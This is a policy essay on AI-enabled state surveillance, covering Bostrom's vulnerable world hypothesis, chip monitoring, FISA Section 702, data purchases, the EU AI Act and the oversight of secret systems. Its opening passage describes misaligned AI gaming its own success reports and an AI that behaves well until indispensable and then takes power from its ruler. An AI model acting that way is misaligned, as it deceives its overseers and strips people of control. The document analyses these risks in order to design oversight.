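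Some decisions leave no time for review before they are made. A system that detects a cyberattack may have to cut off a network within seconds, so an official can only approve the action afterwards. If an agency required human approval first, it would lose to faster attackers, and its officials would be under pressure to approve everything automatically.

A small failure of alignment could go unnoticed under these conditions. Suppose an agency trains its AI to reduce the number of protests and measures success by the AI's own reports. The AI could score well by classing protests as street parties. In a worse case, the AI would have its own aims and behave well until officials could no longer do without it. Forethought points out that a leader might stage a coup with AI of this kind without knowing it was misaligned. If the coup succeeded, the AI could later take power from the leader.

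The prospect of losing power to an AI might deter rulers from building such systems. Some rulers have accepted serious harm to their own states to keep their subordinates weak. Stalin's purges in the late 1930s, for example, killed much of the Red Army's senior command shortly before a major war. A ruler that suspicious might hesitate to entrust the police, the army and the state's records to an AI that nobody fully understands. Forethought also thinks leaders would be less likely to attempt a coup with AI that was obviously misaligned.

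The same suspicion could make AI attractive, because an AI that seems obedient looks safer than a general with a following. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 per cent yearly chance of being overthrown by supporters, and using AI cuts this to 1 per cent but adds a 2 per cent chance that the AI takes over. The ruler's total risk falls from 4 to 3 per cent, so adopting the AI makes sense for the ruler. The population may be much worse off, because an ordinary coup replaces one ruler with another who will also lose power some day, whereas nobody may be able to remove the AI.

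Competition with other states also pushes rulers to hand control to AI, and they can do so in steps so small that none looks decisive. Fear of losing control will therefore probably stop rulers from using AI that visibly misbehaves, but not AI that passes its tests. That fear could leave the public worse off, because a nervous ruler will demand AI that obeys the ruler more completely.

### Questions about the chain of command

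An assessor should first find out who can change the system's instructions, including the written directions to the model, its training, the threshold at which it flags people, and the choice of which version runs. The supplier's engineers may be able to make changes that no one in the ministry can, so job titles are not enough to establish this. The assessor should ask for the names of everyone with that access and a list of recent changes showing who made each one, because an agency that cannot produce that list does not know whom the system obeys.

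Next, the assessor needs to find out who can see that the instructions have changed. A log is of little use if the director can edit it. A court or a parliamentary committee could hold its own copy of the instructions and the model's fingerprint, and compare them with what is running. The assessor can test this by arranging a harmless change without warning and timing how long anyone outside the agency takes to notice.

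The agency should also test the power to stop the system by switching it off for an afternoon and carrying on working. If the staff can't do their jobs without it, or if officials are afraid to try, the power to stop it exists mainly in theory. The assessor should also find out whether the off-switch works when the AI is malfunctioning, and who can switch the system back on.

Finally, does anyone outside the group that runs the system have to agree to changes? An outsider is someone the group cannot appoint, dismiss or defund. Suppose an agency's director sets the threshold for flagging people, an engineer installs it and an inspector records it, but all three owe their jobs to the president. The president can then use the system against anyone, even if the records are perfect. If a judge or a committee that includes the opposition has to approve the change, someone can refuse it. The judge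 or committee also needs a way to check what the change does without relying on the agency or its AI.

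## Deciding whether preventing catastrophe justifies mass surveillance

Governments usually defend mass surveillance as protection against crime and terrorism. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether technology could one day let a few people devastate civilisation, and whether only near-universal surveillance could stop them. If both are true, they could justify almost any intrusion, so both claims need careful checking.

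### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

His main example is the nuclear bomb, which turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would have failed, because physicists would have speculated about the reason for it until some worked it out. Police could not have confiscated every piece of glass. Sooner or later a few people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

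Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

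He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and surveillance is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching citizens help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, and it may be necessary |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the enemy cannot answer | Little, and it could make matters worse |
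| 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight harm | Far more severe global warming | Seldom, since states can penalise polluters afterwards |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly, since nobody intends harm |

Type 2a vulnerabilities call for stronger global governance, and Type 1 vulnerabilities may too. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

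Bostrom looked for gentler solutions to Type 1 vulnerabilities and found them too weak to rely on. Halving the number of would-be destroyers, for example, helps little. Suppose a million people would use a new weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from one to a million. Cutting the million users to 500,000 prevents disaster only if more than 500,000 are needed, which has about a 5 per cent chance.

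### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Encryption gives no protection, because the cameras record whatever the wearer types or reads. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of the ways such a system could be used.

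He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8.2 billion people, $140 each comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. At the prices assumed earlier for street cameras, having a model interpret one frame a second from a single camera would cost about $790 a year, excluding equipment and staff. If that price fell 4.7-fold a year, the slower of the rates that Roodman and Bye found for AI on test questions, the cost would fall below $140 in little more than a year. Cheaper computing would not replace the officers, however. If the AI sent each person's recording to an officer once a month for a ten-minute review, the world would need about 8 million officers.

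The system would also accuse many innocent people. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The 99-per-cent-accurate test described earlier had almost exactly that ratio, and it wrongly flagged about a million people in a country of 100 million.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that its weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it, and he does not conclude that anyone should build the panopticon. Futurism reported that he told a TED audience there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

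Many readers still took Bostrom for an advocate of mass surveillance, and his argument about timing helps explain why. A blogger might explain how to turn last week's laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

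### Tyranny as a competing catastrophe

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that states have come closest to causing devastation on this scale. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. A world government strong enough to suppress dangerous technology would need to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back economic changes that might create rivals, and develop dangerous weapons of its own.

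Bostrom partly anticipates this. In a note, he describes regimes that could kill much of their own population without fear of revolt, because AI police suppress resistance and robots do the work. He classifies this as a Type 2a vulnerability. But he also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if it prevented a frightened government from building a worse one later.

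A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggested that intense surveillance might be needed only during an unusually dangerous period. This would limit the harm if the people running the system agreed to stop. Section 702 is a poor precedent, because American surveillance under it continued after the law lapsed.

Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism drives some people to want civilisation destroyed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. This example is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how large the effect is. By the arithmetic above, even doubling the number of would-be destroyers might raise the risk only slightly, though it would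 matter more if a weapon needed very few users. Ćirković does not think Bostrom's measures are out of proportion to the threat, and accepts that they might be necessary in an unlucky world. But he would first map which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, so that governments could steer away from them.

Democratic control is another difficulty. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the same forum, starts from the best case, in which good people run an effective worldwide surveillance system that voters have approved. The post argues that such agreement is doubtful and that governments would probably extend the system to ordinary crime and perhaps peaceful protest. Malicious people would also have a strong reason to seek jobs in it.

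Bostrom can reply that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns. But he also says the hypothesis is consistent with one superpower imposing the system on everyone else in an emergency. That would avoid the need for agreement by removing most people's political authority over the result. Hobson and Corry (2023) similarly warn in *Existential security* that whoever defines humanity and its emergencies may pursue a powerful group's interests in humanity's name.

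### Whether narrower defences would be enough

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also argues that cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance. One commenter replied that a true black ball devastates civilisation by default, so ordinary defences must already have failed. That is true by definition, but policymakers don't know in advance whether a technology is a black ball. A technology's danger also depends on its surroundings. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond.

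A better reply to the essay is that inventing a defence is not enough, because an attacker may need to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The essay's author answered that relative costs matter most, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose, though even a cheap vaccine would have to reach people before the virus did.

Controlling materials works when a weapon needs something scarce. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. Few people can get plutonium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. For biology, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting everyone buy synthesis machines. Governments could also check the backgrounds of staff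 in certain laboratories.

The United States tightened such checks after the 2001 anthrax attacks. But a determined person can look for a country with laxer rules, and controls on samples do little to stop the spread of dangerous information. Narrower defences are therefore most useful while an attack still requires rare materials, equipment or skills.

### Comparing the expected losses

A hypothetical example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that over the next century there is a 4 per cent chance that a small group devastates civilisation and a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that either outcome counts as a loss of 100. Narrower defences cut the risk of devastation to 2 per cent. Adding universal surveillance cuts it to 0.5 per cent but raises the risk of tyranny to 3 per cent. The everyday loss covers money spent, reduced privacy and mistaken arrests.

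| Policy | Risk of devastation | Risk of tyranny | Everyday cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 4% | 1% | 0 | 5.0 |
| Narrower defences | 2% | 1% | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Narrower defences and universal surveillance | 0.5% | 3% | 0.6 | 4.1 |

Surveillance is better than doing nothing but worse than narrower defences alone (the middle row). Compared with those defences, it lowers the risk of devastation by 1.5 percentage points but raises the risk of tyranny by 2 points. An advocate can therefore make surveillance look justified by leaving out the middle row.

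Surveillance would be the best of the three policies if it added less than 1 percentage point to the risk of tyranny. Bostrom's point about panic could also change the result. If leaving the system unbuilt meant a 2 per cent risk of tyranny, because a frightened government would later build something worse, the last two policies would tie.

The comparison also depends on how bad each outcome is. If the catastrophe were human extinction, counted as a loss of 200, surveillance would have the lower expected loss, at 4.6 compared with 5.1. But devastation as Bostrom defines it could leave 85 per cent of people alive to rebuild, while a truly permanent tyranny would allow no recovery.

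No state has run a worldwide mass surveillance system to prevent catastrophe, so the estimate that would decide whether one is justified is a guess. This uncertainty favours trying narrower defences first, as Bostrom also suggests. He would add that waiting for proof of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, may leave no time to act.

### Watching chips and watching people

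Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because a developer that fears losing may launch its AI before it is safe. Putting cameras on citizens would do little to prevent this as long as only governments and large companies can build superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring computer chips rather than people. The draft treaty would limit the total computation used to train an AI and track the specialised chips this requires. Tracking chips is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive ones from a few suppliers. Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were running existing AI or training new models. Training runs below a set size would need no approval or monitoring.

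Inspecting a data centre in this way is not mass surveillance if the inspectors can check what the chips are doing without reading users' messages. But the treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can produce the same AI with less computation. The methods for enforcing that restriction include interviews and whistleblowers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible ways for inspectors to check compliance, but leaves open which research the treaty should ban. That choice matters for civil liberties because inspectors can count chips in a building but have to question researchers or examine their work to find out what they are studying. Monitoring a few thousand specialists is still very different from monitoring a population. If AI could do the banned research on request, however, inspectors would have a reason to watch everyone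 who used a capable model.

Falling computing requirements would create the same pressure. The time before chip monitoring fails is roughly:

years = ln(N / n) / ln(k)

Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and the smallest group of chips that inspectors can reliably find is 100. If the number needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, monitoring fails after 6.3 years, and a single chip is enough after 10.5. If restrictions on research and chip design slow the decline to a factor of 1.3 each year, monitoring lasts about 26 years. Watching a small number of researchers could therefore delay pressure to watch everyone, but a useful algorithm that leaks even once may stay available permanently.

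If ordinary people could train a dangerous system on their own computers, the danger would become Type 1. A panopticon would then be a risky remedy because, as *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out, it would need an AI that watches everyone and can call out armed police. If that AI were misaligned, the government would have built the danger it was trying to prevent. Even if it were aligned, someone else could still build a misaligned one.

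Nielsen similarly argues that proving an AI is safe doesn't help if bad actors build their own AI. He suggests research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while giving strong guarantees of liberty. He does not offer a design, but notes that most existing surveillance developed with little outside oversight, which leaves obvious room for improvement.

Legislators who approve chip monitoring should track the size of the smallest facility that inspectors must cover. As that minimum size falls, inspections extend to more universities and small companies, and eventually to people's homes.

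## Writing legal limits on collection, purchase and search

A legislature that wants to allow only some surveillance has to choose which step the law will limit. It can restrict what data agencies may collect, buy, or work out from data they already hold. It can also require a warrant before anyone looks a person up, or ban a particular use of the data.

A ban on a specific use is the easiest rule to explain, and breaches of it are the easiest to recognise. If police may not use face recognition on a protest march, nobody has to weigh the benefits on the day. But legislators must think of the use in advance, and officials can argue that what they are doing differs slightly from what the law bans.

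A warrant can deal with cases that no legislator foresaw, because a judge considers the evidence about one person before the intrusion. This works only when the intrusion targets one person, because no judge can weigh the evidence against everybody in a database.

Limits on collection and purchase require less trust in an agency afterwards, since it can't misuse, lose or reanalyse data it never had. But nobody knows beforehand which records will matter. After a bombing, investigators may want the previous month's calls from a number that nobody had reason to watch at the time.

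A limit on analysis would let the agency keep those calls but forbid certain conclusions, such as guesses about people's political views. It is the most precise kind of limit and the hardest to enforce. A new government could repeal it and have the forbidden results within days, because the agency would already hold the data. The limit also weakens over time as AI analysis gets cheaper. If the cost kept falling 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate used earlier, analysing a message would cost about 2,300 times less five years after its collection. Legislators who approve a database therefore also approve whatever later models can find in it. These weaknesses favour limiting collection where most of the data concerns people under no suspicion, and relying on limits on analysis only for data the state has good reason to hold.

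### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) places few limits on collecting foreigners' messages and more on searching them for information about Americans. Suppose an engineer in Istanbul sells parts that could go into missiles. An NSA analyst may target her even if nobody accuses her of a crime, provided she is not American, is probably outside the United States, and is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. The analyst records the reasons and enters her email address as a selector. The NSA can then get her messages from an American email company, which must hand them over, or pick them out of the cables that carry internet traffic through the United States.

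The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certifications, each lasting up to a year, which set out the kinds of intelligence the agencies may seek and the procedures they must follow. No judge approves the choice of the engineer as a target. The court sometimes rejects a certification. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), it rejected a new one on drug trafficking in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans strictly enough. It approved an amended version in April.

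Suppose the engineer has a cousin in Ohio. The law forbids the NSA from targeting him under Section 702, but the agency collects every message between the two, which the government calls incidental collection. An FBI agent can later type the cousin's address into the bureau's part of the database without a warrant. That part is small because the FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025 there were some 10,600 such targets, about 3 per cent of the total.

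| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Americans' identifiers that the FBI searched for | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Americans' identifiers that the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center approved or used to search messages | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The FBI counts these searches in years that run from December to November. It counted 119,383 for 2022, according to FBI statistics cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The number fell by 94 per cent over the next three years, while the number of foreign targets rose by 30 per cent over the last two of those years.

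The figures count search terms rather than people or searches. One American may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. An agent who searches for the same address fifty times adds only one to the total. The FBI's batch search tool can raise the count, because the bureau counts all 50 terms in a batch if one of them concerns an American. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, warned in Senate testimony that searches the FBI did not track could make the true number much higher (Goitein, 2026).

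Nobody outside the government knows how many Americans have messages in the database, because the NSA has refused to estimate the number. If each target exchanged messages with two Americans a year, the agencies would collect messages from up to 700,000 Americans. ODNI says the law does not permit bulk collection, since an analyst has to justify each selector. But the analyst need not suspect the target of anything, and does not select the Americans or justify collecting their messages.

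### The dispute over a warrant

When Congress last renewed Section 702, in April 2024, it tightened the rules on searching the data for information about Americans. FBI searches now exclude Section 702 data unless staff choose to include it. Staff must write down their reasons for each search for an American's information and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days. Congress also banned most FBI searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

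Internal rules probably helped reduce the number of searches, and supporters of the current law can cite the fall as proof that such rules work. Searches fell by 90 per cent, from 57,094 to 5,518, in the year of the reform, and ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to tighter controls and more cautious staff. The number had already halved the year before, so the new law cannot explain the whole decline. However, all the approvals come from inside the executive branch, so a president who wants more searches can appoint people who will approve them.

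The legal case against a warrant is that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares a search to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority in a fraud investigation, which does not require a warrant. But the comparison also supports the case for a warrant, because American law generally makes investigators get a judge's order for the same returns when they suspect a crime unrelated to tax. Congress can therefore restrict searches of data the government already has, whether or not the Constitution requires it to.

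The courts have not settled what the Constitution requires. The district court ruling in Hasbajrami was the first to require a warrant for these searches, and it is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Another objection is practical: an investigator may search for a name to find out whether a lead is worth following, and at that stage would seldom have enough evidence for a warrant. A search that finds nothing can clear someone, such as a traveller who shares a terrorist's name. Other searches are meant to protect the American concerned, such as the victim of a foreign hacking operation. The FBI estimated that 786 of its search terms in 2025 were mainly for this purpose. A law could cover many of those cases by allowing searches with the person's consent, and others through an exception for emergencies.

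The number of warrants would probably be manageable. The four agencies used or approved about 15,100 identifiers for Americans in 2025. If ODNI's example of ten identifiers for one person were typical, that would be about 1,500 people. The surveillance court issued 278 orders that year on applications that required probable cause, so its caseload might grow about sixfold. That would require more judges and staff, but not a new kind of court.

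The government has a stronger case for renewing Section 702 than for opposing a warrant requirement. In November 2026, the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director warned Congress that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* also cites the government's figure that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the main intelligence summary for the president, relies on Section 702. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* credits the programme with helping to stop terrorist plots, catch spies and document atrocities in Ukraine.

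Individual court orders could not replace collection on that scale. In 2025, the agencies had 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require such orders, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. But the 60 per cent figure measures how much the government uses foreigners' messages, not how often officials needed to look up an American without a warrant.

### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 expired partly because of a dispute about who would run the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump made Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, acting Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that a procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June 2026, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. The law was automatically repealed on 12 June.

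Surveillance continued because of a transition rule in the original 2008 law. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order in force when the law expires stays in force until its own end date. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data and are legally protected when they do. They could challenge this in court, but in 2008 the surveillance court held that it could still enforce orders to companies under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

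Once the certification expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wants to collect inside the United States. It may try to avoid this requirement. In June, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Much of the NSA's collection abroad already runs under Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies collect whole datasets without naming a target. According to Just Security, the FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans. If Congress lets one law lapse without limiting the alternatives, some surveillance may move to a programme with weaker rules.

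The timing of renewal became more important after the November elections, when Democrats won control of both chambers of the Congress that meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, supports renewal and wanted it passed before January. He predicted that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has campaigned for years for a warrant requirement, opposed renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to getting those reforms.

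Supporters planned to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 12 November, more than 25 civil-society groups objected that this would avoid proper debate and a separate vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has one division on intelligence and another called "Other Matters", but those titles do not show whether the bill includes a renewal. The next day, Ball (2026), in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*, reported that the White House and Republican leaders wanted Section 702 in a larger package that might combine the defence bill with government funding and an agriculture bill. As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not renewed the law.

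A short renewal of Section 702 could allow collection to continue for about a year after the law expires. If Congress renewed it in December 2026 for six months, the court could approve a new certification just before the law expired in June 2027, and collection could continue until June 2028. With a one-year renewal, it could continue until December 2028, a month before Trump's term ends. Goitein told Ball that an extension of six months or a year would therefore really last 18 months to two years. To keep an extension short, Congress would have to change the transition rule as well as the expiry date.

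### Analysis without a name

Goitein's larger warning in Ball's article is that AI makes the existing safeguards largely redundant. A model could analyse the whole database, including the messages of every American in it. The administration could then argue that it had not searched for any American, because nobody had entered an American's name, address or number.

The technology makes that argument possible. As *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains, a search engine built on a language model converts each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A question about who is organising a protest, the example given earlier, can therefore bring up someone whom nobody named.

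No public evidence shows that an agency has used Section 702 data to profile Americans in this way, and the law would impose some limits. Every search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, whether or not it names an American. A request for a list of the president's critics should fail that test. The database also lacks most of what Americans write. It would contain the cousin's messages to the engineer, but not those to his neighbours unless a neighbour was also in contact with a target.

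The warning is still sound, because the extra protections for Americans, including the lawyer's approval and the Justice Department's audit, apply only when someone uses an American's identifier. If analysts asked questions instead of typing names, the official count of searches could fall from 7,413 to zero while the agencies read more Americans' messages. A warrant requirement with the same trigger would have the same gap, so Congress could pass the reform that Wyden has sought for years without restricting this kind of analysis.

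Just Security describes similar weaknesses in other safeguards. Agencies generally have to delete information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign-intelligence purpose. A model could write plausible reasons for keeping millions of messages, leaving the official to sign them in batches. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and anyone who wants the name must file a request that leaves a record. A model given enough reports might work out the name from context, so no one would have to file a request.

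Just Security argues that Congress should at least make agencies disclose how their models perform and affect Americans, and show that the rules on deletion, names and searches still work when they use these models. Agencies should bear this burden of proof. An agency that can't show that its deletion rule still leads to deletions should not be allowed to rely on that rule.

### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

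Data the government buys can supply much of what Section 702 lacks. A weather app might record its users' locations and pass them to an advertising company, which sells them to a data broker, which sells them to an agency. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police need a warrant to get seven days of a phone's past location records from the phone company. Agencies have interpreted this ruling as covering data they demand, but not data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memo to Wyden's office, and disclosed that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search purchased location data from phones in the United States.

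Five searches are not mass surveillance, and an internal approval process limited them. But the purchased data already covered a great many people, and an agency that ran a model over it could list everyone who visited a mosque and a protest in the same week. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says that the government wants to use AI on both purchased data and incidentally collected messages. This issue was also part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over what Anthropic's models may do.

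There is a case for restricting government agencies' data purchases more tightly than a retailer's, because the government can arrest people. The best argument against such limits is that anyone else can buy the same data. If a retailer or a foreign spy service can purchase a soldier's movements, it seems odd to forbid the soldier's own government to look at them. But Congress can also restrict other buyers, as it did in a 2024 law that forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies that they control.

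*Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?*, by the American civil-liberties group Restore the Fourth, sets out the usual proposal that an agency should need a warrant to buy data if it would need one to get the data directly. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act took roughly this approach. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would combine limits on purchases with a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches. Ball reports that Congress rarely gives time to surveillance reform except when a power is about to expire, so renewing Section 702 without changes would probably end the chance to pass either measure for now.

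Friedman and Citron (2024) oppose bulk collection and retention by the government, and use Section 702 as a baseline for judging domestic surveillance. Buying Americans' data falls well short of that baseline. An analyst who wants the engineer's emails has to justify choosing her, under procedures that a court reviews every year, whereas an agency can buy the movements of a whole American city with no court involved.

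A law that bans agencies from buying data should also cover access to data, conclusions drawn from it (whoever does the analysis), and data that a company gives away free. If the law covers only the purchase of "records", it might miss an agency that pays for an account to search a broker's copy. It might also miss a broker that runs the model itself and sells only the conclusion, such as a list of 400 people who probably attended a march.

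Even a well-drafted purchase ban would not cover what people publish themselves. The experiments on anonymous forum accounts described earlier used public posts, which nobody had to buy. To stop a government from identifying its anonymous critics this way, a legislature has to restrict the analysis itself.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly restricts uses of AI, leaving collection to other laws. Its bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI to assess someone's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act also forbids building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions.

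Those exceptions are substantial. Police may use live recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the results.

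The word "solely" weakens the Act's ban on predicting crime. Police break the law if they rely only on a system that scores people on age, address and personality, but they may use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. They could therefore start with one real but minor fact, such as a suspect's phone number in someone's contacts, and base most of their suspicion of that person on the model's score. The Act also bans software that infers emotions at work and in schools, but not in police interviews, where police would find the "core motivation" cameras on show in Beijing most useful.

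The Act treats searching recorded footage for a face more leniently than live recognition. It classes such searches as "high-risk", which makes them legal under conditions. To search for a suspect, police need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They may not search indiscriminately. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for police systems. The proposal left the existing bans in place.

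The largest gap is national security, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A police force would need to fit one of the exceptions to run live face recognition at every station in a city, but an intelligence service could run the same software on the same cameras outside the Act. The service would still have to respect the right to private life, but when the European Court of Human Rights applied that right to bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch*, it required safeguards and did not ban the practice. If the police and the intelligence service shared one system, the Act should apply because the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security. Legislators should therefore ask who else uses an intelligence service's system.

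The European bans have one advantage over the American rules on searches. They apply to what the machine does, whereas the special protections in Section 702 depend on the search terms a person types. Live face recognition breaks the law when software compares the faces of passers-by with a list, even if no officer is watching the screen.

### Would the rule still bind if no human looked?

Suppose a model reads every message an agency holds and gives each person a risk score. Another program uses the scores to decide whom airport staff take aside. No official reads a message or searches for a name. A legislator can test any proposed rule against this example before voting on it.

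| Rule | Does it bind? | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or a warrant before a search for an American's identifier | Only if the software uses an identifier | Cover any result about an American, however the system found it |
| Limit on collection | Yes, for data the agency has not collected | Cover other agencies and other legal powers |
| Limit on purchase | Yes, for data the agency has not bought | Cover access, free data and ready-made conclusions |
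| Removing names from reports | No, since the program can use the score without a report | Forbid working out the names by machine |
| European ban on live face recognition by police | Yes, unless an exception applies | Cover intelligence services |
| European ban on crime prediction based solely on profiling | Yes, if the score relies on nothing else | Replace "solely" with "mainly" |

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a test of human observability, which is nearly the opposite of this one. But it addresses a real problem, because if every automated step counted as a search, an agency would need a warrant to run a spam filter.

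A workable rule could let software store, sort and index messages freely but require approval once it produces something about an identifiable person that an official or another program could act on, such as a name, a score or a place on a list. A spam filter would need no warrant. Scoring a traveler at an airport would need the same approval as searching for that person by name. A system that scored everyone would need a justification for each person, which no agency could honestly provide.

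That wording should also apply any deletion deadline to models trained on the data, even though an agency may have to retrain a model without the deleted messages to comply. A model trained on intercepted messages may retain what it learned about the cousin in Ohio after the agency has deleted his emails, and it produces nothing about him until somebody asks.

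## Overseeing secret systems with inspectors, records and privacy technology

A law requiring approval before software scores travellers achieves little if nobody outside the agency knows the software exists. Travellers can't complain about the software because they don't know why airport staff stopped them, so an inspector, a court or a parliamentary committee has to check on their behalf.

Such an overseer has to know about the system and have access to its data and instructions. It also needs staff who can test the system, because otherwise it can only repeat the agency's description. An overseer should not lose a job or a budget over a critical report. And because an agency can ignore advice, the overseer needs the power to stop any misuse it finds.

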